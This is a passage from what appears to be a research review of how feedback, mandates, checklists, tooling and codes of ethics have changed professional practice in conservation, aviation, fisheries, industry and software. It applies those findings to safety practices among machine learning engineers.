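| Vulnerable land, such as steep slopes | 211 | 27% | 7% | 82% |
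| Expecting a higher yield | 29 | 28% | 0% | 90% |

(The last column uses a somewhat different, usually smaller, set of tests.)

Knowing about a particular practice predicted adoption better than general awareness of agriculture's effects did, much as specific beliefs were better predictors than general ones in the environmental surveys. But norm activation theory concerns a narrower belief, that one's own farm does harm. Too few studies had measured that belief for the reviewers to include it, and few had measured social norms. The review therefore gives little reason to accept or reject the theory.

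The review by Prokopy and colleagues relates to value-belief-norm theory only through its finding about stewards. They interpreted this finding, after the fact, as consistent with Stern's account, because farmers who see themselves as stewards feel responsible for the land and for the people it affects. Of the 71 studies that mentioned any theory, 21 used microeconomics and 14 used a theory of how innovations spread, while value-belief-norm theory was too rare to have its own category. Okumah and colleagues ran a more direct test and found that both norm theories fitted poorly, but it included only seven papers on land management.

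Lu, Ranjan and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of agricultural conservation intentions, behaviors, and practices*, found that stewardship was more important for permanent practices than for operational ones. If this is right, a farmer's convictions may do more to produce a lasting change to the land than to sustain a routine that takes effort every season, and most AI safety practices are closer to that kind of routine.

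More than a quarter of the factors may matter, even though 76% of the tests found no effect. If every factor mattered but each test had only a one-in-four chance of detecting its effect, about three quarters of the tests would still find nothing. The 7% of results that were negative are harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Some factors may encourage one practice and discourage another. The studies also used very different statistical models, which can change the sign of a result even when farmers behave the same way.

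About half of the studies relied on postal surveys, so the behaviour was mostly self-reported. Few recorded how much of a farm a practice covered, and hardly any checked whether farmers kept it up. They also tended to leave out subsidies, markets and other outside pressures, so some changes attributed to farmers' attitudes may have been caused by payments.

### Telling wildlife managers what works

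People who manage nature reserves or plan species protection already know that the species are in danger, but they may not know which measures would help. In Schwartz's theory, a person has to believe that an action would work before feeling obliged to take it.

*The effect of scientific evidence on conservation practitioners' management decisions* (Walsh, Dicks and Sutherland, 2014) tested whether a summary of research would change managers' plans. The study surveyed 92 practitioners from 26 countries about 28 ways to protect birds from predators, ranging from clearing rats and other mammals off islands to putting out lion dung to scare away cats. On average, participants had heard of 57% of the measures and used 18.5%. They then read a summary of the published studies on each measure and said whether they were more or less likely to use it.

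On average, participants changed how likely they were to use 45.7% of the measures, and 85 of the 92 participants changed this for at least one measure. They moved towards measures that a separate panel of experts had judged effective and away from those with little or no supporting evidence. For example, after reading about artificial nests designed to keep predators out, 47% said they were more likely to use them, and 78% of that group had never used them before. Many of the people who didn't change their minds were already using the best methods, so they were not necessarily stubborn. Participants with more years of experience changed less often, although they had not known the research any better beforehand.

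All of these changes were intentions, stated immediately after reading. The study had no comparison group, and asking people whether a document made them more or less likely to do something encourages them to report a change. The team recruited participants through chains of contacts, so managers who distrust research were probably underrepresented. Walsh and colleagues also cite a medical study that recorded decisions about real patients. When physicians received the results of a literature search on a patient's treatment, they changed 18% of their decisions. The two figures come from different professions, but the lower one is a more realistic guide to what a summary can do.

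Reports from the following years suggest that conservation as a whole changed little. According to Mongabay's *Conservation community failing to use evidence to make decisions, scientists say* (2017), Sutherland and his colleague Claire Wordley found that intuition, experience and anecdote were still central to conservation practice. *The use of evidence in decision-making by practitioners* (2020) reports that personal experience is usually the most important source. Neither report tracked the people who read the summaries, so the 92 participants may have acted on what they read while most of their colleagues never saw it.

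### Monitoring airline captains

An experiment at Virgin Atlantic recorded behaviour on every flight for which data existed. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2019), in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, studied all 335 eligible captains over more than 40,000 flights between January 2013 and March 2015. They measured three ways of saving fuel:

- recalculating the fuel load once the aircraft's final weight is known, and not loading more than 200 kg too much
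- using no more fuel in the air than the flight plan predicts
- shutting down at least one engine while taxiing to the gate

All three were already part of the airline's standard procedures, and captains had the final say over each. Before the study, captains did each one on fewer than half of their flights.

In January 2014, the airline told every captain that it would start measuring these practices in February. The researchers then randomly divided the captains into four groups. One heard nothing more. Another received a monthly letter at home showing the percentage of flights on which they had carried out each practice. A third received the same letter with personal targets, set 25 percentage points above their own earlier rate and capped at 90%. In the last group, each target a captain met in a month also earned £10 for charity, up to £240 over the eight months. No captain's pay depended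 on the results, because the pilots' unions were strong enough to rule that out.

| | Fuel load | In flight | Taxiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flights before the study | 42% | 31% | 34% |
| Change in the group that was only monitored | +3.3 points | +13.2 points | +3.8 points |
| Further gain from feedback | Not clear | Not clear | +7.9 points |
| Further gain from feedback and targets | Not clear | +4.7 points | +8.8 points |
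| Further gain from feedback, targets and charity | Not clear | +3.7 points | +9.6 points |

The further gains were measured by comparing randomly assigned groups, so they are good evidence of cause and effect. When the researchers combined the groups, captains with targets did better on all three practices than those without, but the researchers could not establish that targets improved on feedback alone. Adding charity donations to the targets had no measurable effect. Only 18 of the 85 captains in that group chose which charity to support, and the rest supported the default one, so the donations may not have interested them much.

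The evidence on monitoring is weaker. The unions and the airline insisted on telling everyone about the study, which left no unmonitored captains for comparison, so Gosnell and colleagues had to compare the same captains before and after the announcement. Engine shutdowns were already becoming more common before then, and adjusting for that trend lowers the estimated effect of monitoring from 12.5 points to 3.8. The researchers' headline estimate is that the study saved 7,769 tonnes of fuel, worth $6.1 million, but only 1,355 tonnes of that (17%) came from differences between the random groups.

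The announcement told captains that the airline was watching, but it also named three practices that management cared about and described the study as part of a sustainability programme. Captains may have responded to the scrutiny, to a clearer idea of what their employer expected, or to a reminder about emissions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although the weak response to the charity donations suggests that altruism was not the main influence. Routine sessions in a flight simulator had no detectable effect on the three practices, so training in general was not enough to change them.

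The monthly letters stopped in October 2014, and the data cover about six months after that. For fuel loading and flying, captains who had received letters fell back to the level of those who had only been monitored. That level was still higher than before the study, perhaps because captains had formed habits or thought the airline was still watching. For taxiing, the effect of monitoring disappeared, but captains who had received targets stayed six to eight points ahead.

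One of the lasting gains looks suspiciously large. The share of flights on which the monitored-only group met the in-flight standard was 13 percentage points higher during the study than before it, and 24 points higher afterwards. Monitoring is unlikely to have had a larger effect after it ended, so something else was probably also changing at the airline.

Targets can also make people neglect what isn't measured. Delays didn't increase, and the airline reported no safety incidents related to fuel, but the researchers lacked the detailed safety data needed to look for smaller risks.

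### How households compare

Most experiments on environmental behaviour involve households, so they are a useful benchmark for the captains. In 2019, Claudia Nisa and colleagues pooled randomised trials with about three million observations. The average effect was very small, about 0.09 standard deviations, and they found no evidence that it lasted once an intervention ended. Changing how a choice is presented, such as by making the greener option the default, had the largest average effect, though researchers had tried it on only a few behaviours.

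Magnus Bergquist and colleagues combined ten earlier meta-analyses in 2023, covering 430 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, they estimated an average improvement of seven percentage points. In the largest studies, the improvement was about two points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, followed by asking for a commitment, then education and feedback.

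The captains' response to feedback fits this pattern fairly well. They improved by eight points on one practice and showed no clear gain on the other two. The experiment did not test peer comparison or payment, the two methods with the best record among households.

### Shrimp nets that let turtles out

The largest change in professional practice among these cases required a law and took several decades. Shrimp boats tow a net along the seabed for two or three hours at a time, and sea turtles caught in it may drown because they breathe air. In 1976, the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS, also called NOAA Fisheries) began looking for a way to prevent this.

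The first designs put a panel of mesh across the mouth of the net. Jenkins reports in *Reducing Sea Turtle Bycatch in Trawl Nets*, a history of the agency's research, that one version kept out only 30% of turtles and lost 38% to 53% of the shrimp. Shrimpers had long used a metal grid to keep jellyfish out of their catch, and the agency adapted it into the turtle excluder device, or TED. Shrimp pass between the bars into the end of the net, while a turtle hits the grid and leaves through an opening. By the early 1980s the device released 97% of turtles, and the agency found no significant loss of shrimp in its tests.

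In 1981 the agency started a voluntary programme, holding workshops and demonstrations and supplying devices to fishers who wanted them. It then made the device smaller and easier to store, and in 1983 renamed it the "trawling efficiency device" to advertise that it also kept out rubbish and unwanted fish. According to NOAA Fisheries' *History of Turtle Excluder Devices*, limited numbers of fishers in six states adopted it, and most of the interest seemed to come from the reduction in unwanted fish. The agency "tried hard" to persuade shrimpers but failed, according to Legal Planet's *Another regulatory success story* (2012).

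Information and a lower cost were therefore not enough, but shrimpers had some good reasons to hesitate. NOAA Fisheries acknowledges that fishers still reported losing shrimp after the devices became compulsory, and that some early designs broke in rough conditions. A device that performs well in a government test can perform worse on a working boat, and the shrimper bears the loss.

The agency made TEDs compulsory in 1987. Lawsuits followed, and the rules changed repeatedly. In July 1989, about 200 boats crowded the channel at Galveston and 300 blocked access to Corpus Christi, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1989). The commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, suspended the requirement and let crews fish without the devices if they raised their nets every 105 minutes. The Coast Guard found that almost all crews ignored this limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mosbacher's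 About-Face Cheers Environmentalists*, and Mosbacher restored the requirement. Shrimpers said they lost up to 40% of their catch with the devices, a figure government biologists called greatly inflated.

By far the most controversial part of the plan in NMFS (1992) was the proposal to require TEDs all year, inshore and offshore, and end the option of shorter tows. That year, TEDs became compulsory, with minor exceptions, on otter trawls, the main offshore gear. Small boats using skimmer trawls inshore could still limit their tows to 55 minutes instead. Observers later found that crews were not keeping to that limit either, and in 2021 the agency required TEDs on skimmer boats longer than 40 feet.

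Both time limits failed because they required a busy crew to interrupt its work many times a day, usually with nobody watching. A TED needs fitting and maintenance, but then it works on every tow without anyone making a decision, much like a default.

#### Redesign and enforcement

The devices improved quickly once regulation was on the way. The proposed rules prompted the University of Georgia to develop and test lighter, smaller and cheaper versions. From 1987, the agency concentrated on designs from the fishing industry, and it eventually evaluated, tested or modified more than 30. Sinkey Boone, from Georgia, invented one without the bulky frame, and Ernest Anthony, from Louisiana, invented one that let weeds pass through instead of clogging the grid.

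In 1989, Congress also required countries that sell wild-caught shrimp to the United States to protect turtles to a similar standard. American shrimpers then had less reason to fear that foreign competitors would undercut them. Nobody can say how much the mandate, the better designs and the import rule each contributed, because all three arrived within a few years. The mandate also encouraged some of the redesign, so those two influences were not separate.

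Making the device compulsory didn't ensure that crews used it properly. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) cites a compliance rate of about 66% in the Gulf of Mexico between March and November 2011, more than twenty years after the mandate. A correctly fitted device still catches about 3% of turtles, whereas a badly fitted one can, according to NOAA Fisheries, catch all of them. The agency has to keep the average at or below 12%. If every faulty net caught every turtle, that would allow only about 9% of nets to be faulty:

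0.91 × 3% + 0.09 × 100% ≈ 12%

Most faults are less serious than that, so the fleet can tolerate more of them. But the number of boats carrying a TED would have been a poor measure of how many turtles escaped.

The agency now combines enforcement with help. Its specialists inspect nets at the dock before the season, teach crews how to fit the devices, train the officers who board boats, and repair minor faults on the spot so crews can keep fishing. NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Bycatch in Shrimp Trawls Through Education* (2026) reports compliance above 90% in the Gulf and attributes it to this work. The claim is plausible, because a crew may not know that its grid is badly angled. But penalties remained in force throughout, and regulators had discussed closing the fishery if too many turtles were caught, either of which might also have raised compliance. The two compliance rates may also come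 from different kinds of inspection.

Gear changes have worked in other fisheries too. Hilborn, Gilman and colleagues report in *Reviews in Fisheries Science and Aquaculture* that these changes cut the accidental capture of protected species in working fisheries by 40% to nearly 100%. They add that relatively few studies have followed a change across a whole fleet, and fleets where it failed may be less likely to be documented.

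Some shrimpers still object. In 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the Louisiana Shrimp Association's challenge to a 2019 rule requiring some boats to use the devices, according to Turtle Island Restoration Network's *U.S. Appeals Court Rules to Protect Imperiled Sea Turtles from Drowning* (2026). Inspection records can't show whether shrimpers who comply have come to feel responsible for turtles, or would keep using the devices if the law changed.

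## What has changed professional practice in engineering and software?

Factories, airlines and software companies have tried to make work safer with feedback, training, codes of ethics and equipment that needs no decision from its user. Researchers have often measured the results with observers, injury records or finished code instead of questionnaires. The people they studied are mostly employees, as most machine learning engineers are. But some of the practices protect the worker, such as wearing earplugs in a factory, while others protect strangers, such as storing passwords securely.

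### Safety climate and accidents

Almost every company says that safety comes first, so employees judge how much priority it really has over speed or output by watching what happens when a job is late. Researchers call this shared judgement the safety climate, and measure it by asking employees in questionnaires, for example, whether their supervisor wants people to break the rules when the pressure rises.

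*Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) pooled 120 samples with 81,213 people. Individuals' perceptions of safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries, accounting for 24% and 2% of the variation. An earlier meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found the same two correlations for individuals, but a much stronger correlation with accidents, −0.39, when it compared whole workgroups. Most individuals have no accident in a given year whatever they do, so one person's record is largely luck, and adding up a team's accidents removes some of that luck.

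The figure for behaviour is probably too high, because 92% of the individual outcomes in the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled came from workers' own reports, so the same people described both their managers and themselves. The link with accidents is harder to explain by self-reporting. Among workgroups, it was −0.42 where the injuries came from medical or official records, and −0.21 in the two studies that relied on workers' reports.

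Accidents may also affect the safety climate. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may conclude that management doesn't care. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate slightly better (−0.29) than the climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). Sharon Clarke had found the reverse in 2006. Her correlation was −0.22 in studies that measured accidents first and −0.35 in studies that measured climate first, but there were only six of those. To show that a better climate makes people work more safely, researchers need an experiment that changes the climate.

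### Feedback for supervisors

Most of the experiments try to change what supervisors say. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that a company's overall safety climate affected behaviour only through the climate in each workgroup. They also found that workgroups in the same company differed because supervisors used their discretion differently. If the same holds in AI companies, an engineer's manager affects their safety practices more than the chief executive's speeches do.

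Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, also theorized that people neglect their own safety because protective gear is immediately uncomfortable and slows them down, while the injuries it prevents go unseen. A worker who leaves out his earplugs and feels fine learns that he can leave them out again. An engineer who skips a test can learn the same lesson, because most versions of a model contain no dangerous fault, and if one does, she may never meet the person it harms. A supervisor who notices and comments on whether people take precautions gives them an immediate reason to do so.

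Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested a way to get supervisors in a metal-processing plant to talk with workers about safety more often. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors learned how often those conversations had dealt with safety, and their own managers used the same figures to tell them that safety had priority. In the 18 workgroups whose supervisors received this feedback, the share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%, minor injuries fell, and earplug use and safety climate improved. None of these measures changed in the 18 comparison groups.

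Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, extended the method to three more companies. They measured supervisors' conversations and workers' behaviour for two months, gave supervisors feedback every two weeks for three months, and then continued measuring for four months. Observers visited each workgroup twice a week with a checklist and recorded, for example, whether workers in the canning section wore gloves, safety shoes and glasses.

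| Workplace | Conversations that covered safety, before | Four months after feedback ended | Unsafe behaviour, before | Unsafe behaviour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining | 35% | 70% | About 20% | Near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning | 25% | 65% | About 30% | Near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 54% | 68% | 16% | Near zero |
| Milk products | 15% | Nearly 50% | Above 30% | About 30% |

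In the refinery and the milk plant, supervisors kept talking about safety more often after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria think this happened because senior managers had begun to treat safety as part of a supervisor's job. In the milk plant, the practice that took the most effort, keeping doors closed, improved least. Workers pushing carts had to stop twice at every door to open and close it, and many kept jamming the doors open.

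These three projects had no comparison groups, so other changes may have caused some of the improvement. A multinational had recently bought a stake in the pasta plant and was already pressing for fewer accidents, and the milk plant had just hired a safety officer. Zohar and Luria also report correlations as strong as −0.91 between safety conversations and unsafe behaviour. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two things that change steadily over the same few months will correlate strongly.

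Zohar and Polachek (2014) ran a stricter test in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, choosing at random which supervisors received feedback. Seven to nine workers described their most recent conversation with each supervisor, who then had two individual feedback sessions within 12 weeks on how well they combined safety with production. For example, a supervisor talking about the schedule would mention the safety rule that mattered most for that job instead of ending with a reminder to be careful. An engineering manager could similarly ask which tests are still missing whenever she discusses a launch date.

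Slides by Zohar (2014) describe a study in which the supervisors of 14 groups of workers received feedback, with 14 other groups for comparison. Safety climate and teamwork improved only in the feedback groups, where workers also felt less overloaded. Two experts inspected the workplaces without knowing which groups were which, and their audit scores also improved only in the feedback groups. But workers in the comparison groups reported behaving more safely too, which Zohar attributes to the way the project worked. Perhaps answering questions about their supervisor's safety messages made them think about safety, or made them want to seem careful. Researchers relying only on workers' reports of their own behaviour would have missed the difference that the inspectors found.

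The evidence comes from few researchers and covers short periods. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) lists only eight earlier tests of safety climate interventions, and Zohar was an author of three.

### Equipment, training and rules

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015, only about a third of which were of high quality. Interventions aimed at a workgroup or an organisation prevented more accidents than those aimed at individuals. Physical changes, such as putting a barrier around a machine or removing the hazard, worked best, particularly when nobody had to decide whether to use them.

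Interventions to improve safety climate had modest effects, and most studies followed them for only a short time. Laws and inspections also had small effects, but they reach so many workplaces that they could prevent many accidents. Safety training did little unless employers combined it with other measures.

*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 100 samples, found that safety training raised knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but raised participation (voluntary acts such as suggesting an improvement) by only 0.25. An employer who tests engineers at the end of a course on responsible AI will therefore probably overestimate how much the course changes their work.

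### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). They told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

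In April 1976, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that went wrong. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA receives the reports, removes the names and looks for hazards that others should know about. Pilots have less to fear from NASA because it cannot take away their licences.

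Under the system, the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation it learns of in some other way, such as from radar, if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This waiver applies only to unintentional violations by people with a clean record over the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and the FAA may still put the violation on record.

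The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to file reports that help others. A pilot who has drifted from her assigned altitude may file mainly to protect herself, but the next crew still benefits. SKYbrary's encyclopaedia article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024) states that immunity is meant to bring out lapses that might otherwise go unreported. NASA received over 106,000 reports in 2023 and more than two million in total, and says that nobody's identity has ever leaked.

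Nobody has measured how much of this is due to immunity, because it was introduced together with confidentiality and an independent agency. The number of reports also doesn't show how much safer flying became, since more reports could mean that pilots are more willing to report or that more is going wrong.

AI engineers would need a different kind of protection than pilots do. A pilot usually reports her own mistake, which a regulator could punish. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test is often describing her manager's decision, and she fears losing her job or reputation. A regulator's promise not to fine her would be little help. Removing her name from the report might not be enough either if only a few people knew about the test.

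### Showing programmers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, revised its code of ethics in 2018 and intends it to guide ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

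All of them then chose between two actions in 11 situations, most adapted from questions on a programmers' forum. The code made no statistically significant difference to their choices in any situation, for students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the situation about a duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of the others. With groups of about 50, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 25 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the study tested what a written code adds to a general reminder. All the choices were hypothetical.

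One result suggests that a concrete case may work better than principles. In a scenario modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, developers chose whether to write software that behaves differently during an official test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story agreed to write it, compared with about a quarter of the students who did not recognise the story. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may already have cared more.

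McNamara and colleagues also cite earlier research by Susan Harrington, who found that codes of ethics had little effect on whether computing staff misused computers. Denial of responsibility had a larger effect, as norm activation theory would predict.

### Asking for a secure password

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn studied what developers do when nobody mentions security. A website should never store passwords as plain text, because anyone who steals the database could read them. Instead, it should add a different random value to each password, put the combination through a slow, one-way calculation, and store the result. At each login, the program repeats the calculation and compares the results.

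In laboratory studies published in 2017 and 2018, computer science students wrote the registration system for a social network. The researchers told some of them to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. None of the students in the second group stored the passwords securely, though many said afterwards that they would have done so for a real company.

To test that excuse, the team hired 43 freelancers online for a similar job in 2019, presenting it as ordinary paid work. The freelancers behaved much like the students and rarely protected the passwords unless the client asked. Some who tried to protect them used methods that were years out of date, or an encoding that anyone can reverse. In 2020 the team repeated the study with 36 developers employed by German companies. These developers did better overall than the students and freelancers, but explicitly asking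 them to protect the passwords still made a significant difference.

These studies measured finished code, which makes them better evidence than a questionnaire about attitudes to security. A single sentence in the instructions changed what people built, probably without changing their values. They learned from it that the client considered security part of the job. In Schwartz's terms, it may have made them aware of the need and responsible for meeting it, but they may also simply have done what the customer wanted.

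The weak methods show that developers who are asked to protect a password can sincerely try and still leave it exposed because they don't know how to protect it. Because the studies used single tasks, they can't show whether developers would protect passwords in their next project without being asked again.

### Workshops without a security expert

Charles Weir and colleagues at Lancaster University developed a series of workshops to help teams that have no security specialist. The workshops take about six hours over three months. In one exercise, teams imagine who might attack their product and how, then choose which threats to deal with. The researchers tested the programme in three organisations and interviewed developers before it, immediately after it and a year later. Developers described lasting improvements, especially where they had known little about security at the start.

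Product managers often decide how much time goes into security, and many give it low priority. In trials published in 2022 with 88 developers in eight organisations, a later version of the workshops helped teams explain security problems as business problems and persuade product managers to schedule the work. The workshops seemed to work best when the team's own leader ran them.

The programme combines several influences that the environmental theories treat separately. Developers notice a threat to their own product, learn what they can do about it and agree, in front of colleagues, on who will do it. That makes it more promising than a lecture, but the evidence is weaker than in the password studies. Neither trial had randomly chosen comparison teams. The results come largely from interviews and recorded discussions with participants, and nobody measured whether the products had fewer security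 flaws.

### Warnings that arrive at the right moment

Static analysis tools read a program without running it and flag likely mistakes. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described Google's experience with them in a 2018 article. In 2009 the company asked engineers to work through warnings that one such tool had produced about existing code. The engineers reviewed 3,954 and considered 44% of them worth a bug report, but fixed only 16%.

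Google later built a system called Tricorder, which shows warnings during code review, when a colleague checks a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. At that point, the engineer who wrote the change still has the code in mind and knows that the reviewer can see the warning too. By early 2018, reviewers were clicking a button to request a fix more than 5,000 times a day, and engineers were clicking "not useful" about 250 times a day.

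Google had also removed many poor warnings by then, so better timing was not the only change. Facebook's experience is a cleaner comparison. In 2019 Dino Distefano and colleagues reported that developers fixed almost none of the faults when the company first gave them lists from its analysis tool, but fixed over 70% when the same tool reported faults during code review. The rate rose because fixing a fault took less effort, not because the developers had become more conscientious. They no longer had to return to code they had finished weeks before.

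Warnings stop working when too many are false. Suppose one in 100 code changes contains a certain fault, and a tool catches 90% of the faulty changes but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it will flag 90 faulty ones and 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of its warnings will be right, and engineers who dismiss them all will usually be correct. For 90% of the warnings to be right, the tool could flag no more than about one in 1,000 sound changes.

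Google allowed tools in code review only if engineers acted on at least 90% of their warnings. The drawback is that this rule excludes tools that find serious faults but raise many false alarms. Tests for harmful behaviour in AI models may often fall into this group, since people disagree about which answers are harmful.

### A language that prevents the mistake

A warning still leaves the decision to the engineer. Google has gone further with Android, its operating system for phones, by changing the programming languages in which engineers write new code. Much of the older code is in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. An attacker can use such a mistake to take over a phone. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Kotlin and Java prevent most of these mistakes, and a Rust program usually won't compile until the programmer has removed them.

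Google has published the share of Android's security vulnerabilities that are due to memory errors:

| Year | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The number fell as well as the share, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share wasn't just due to other vulnerabilities becoming more common. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code because engineers find and fix many of them over the years, so writing new code in a different language was enough to reduce the total quickly.

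Google estimated in November 2025 that Android's C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines and its Rust code about 0.2. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, since researchers have had much longer to search the older code and Google introduced other protections in the same years. But these factors could hardly explain a difference of several thousand times. Rust also seems to have saved time. Engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in code review.

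None of this required programmers to worry more about attackers. A programmer who uses Rust can skip every step of norm activation, because her program doesn't compile if it has a memory error, and she has to fix the error whether or not she cares about security. The same is true of an AI agent that writes the code. Conviction mattered earlier, among the people who argued for the new language and the managers who paid for the change.

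Rust programmers can still bypass the protection by marking a passage as "unsafe" and taking responsibility for its memory themselves, which some low-level code requires. Rust also does not protect against other hazards, so a medical chatbot written entirely in Rust can recommend a fatal dose. A program cannot check for harmful advice the way it checks for memory safety, because nobody has defined harmful advice as precisely. An AI company can automatically block the release of a model that has not gone through a certain test, but people still have to decide what to test, whether the test is good enough and what to do about a borderline result.

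### Checklists that people tick but don't follow

A rule can also lead people to record a practice they didn't carry out. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and asking whether anyone expects heavy bleeding. The team reads them aloud at three points in an operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with about as many treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

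Ontario, Canada, then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all reported using it in almost every operation. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could have been due to chance.

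Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. The original study also had no comparison hospitals, so its results may include the effects of other improvements. But some surgical teams were probably completing the form without having the conversation. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist before the first incision, but the teams had carried out an average of 4 of its 13 checks, and no team had carried out all of them.

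The eight hospitals in the original study had volunteered, and local teams had introduced the checklist with training and support. Many Ontario hospitals, however, had to adopt it by a deadline. Checklists are easy to mandate and count, both in surgery and in machine learning, where some conferences ask paper authors to complete one. The Texas researchers discovered how unreliable the completed forms were only because they had put observers in the operating theatre.

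## What has been tried with machine learning practitioners, and how does it compare?

Since 2019, conferences, universities and companies have tried to change how machine learning practitioners work by asking them to write about harms, share their code, fill in checklists or discuss risk. They mostly reached researchers who publish papers, not engineers who maintain products. There are few good comparisons, and the review of 161 studies of practitioners found only two controlled experiments.

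### Writing about harm in order to publish

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. Researchers badly want to publish there, so the conference had a lot of leverage over them, but it used little of it. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors received limited official guidance.

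In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", which the rules allowed. Opting out was most common in theory papers (25%) and rarest in papers on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). The statements averaged 169 words and used words for benefits more often than words for harms. The 10% figure probably understates how many authors made no real attempt, because the researchers counted anything over 60 words as a genuine one. In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

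The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and other ethical questions, so writing the statement was part of their job. Most authors had to write theirs as an extra task before a deadline.

A new ethics review at the same conference affected few papers but had clearer results. Reviewers could flag a submission, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

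NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and put a question about harm into a general checklist, where it has lasted longer than the statement did. In the version in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts, and are told to explain why if they answer "no" or "not applicable". Authors can answer such questions without much thought. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper about using language models in peer review, reports in its checklist that no negative societal impacts were identified, then names two potential negative uses in the next answer.

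The best recent evidence on checklists comes from EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference that published its authors' checklist answers for 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of 3,214 papers. In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks, while authors answered "yes" far more often to questions about data and experiments. Some who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical shortcomings. About 6% of checklists contained contradictions, such as a "no" to a general question and a "yes" to a detailed one that depended on it.

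Jinnath and Zhao also judged 45% of the explanations for "no" answers inadequate, because authors had left them blank or written ten words or fewer. The test is crude, since ten words can be enough to say that a study had no human participants. Many papers on language also carry no serious risk. Even so, the papers' authors apparently knew their answers would be public, and this did not make them careful.

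### Why researchers began to share their code

NeurIPS had more success with reproducibility, meaning that other people can run the same experiment and get the same result. In 2019 it told authors that they were expected, but not required, to release code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74% in 2019, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020).

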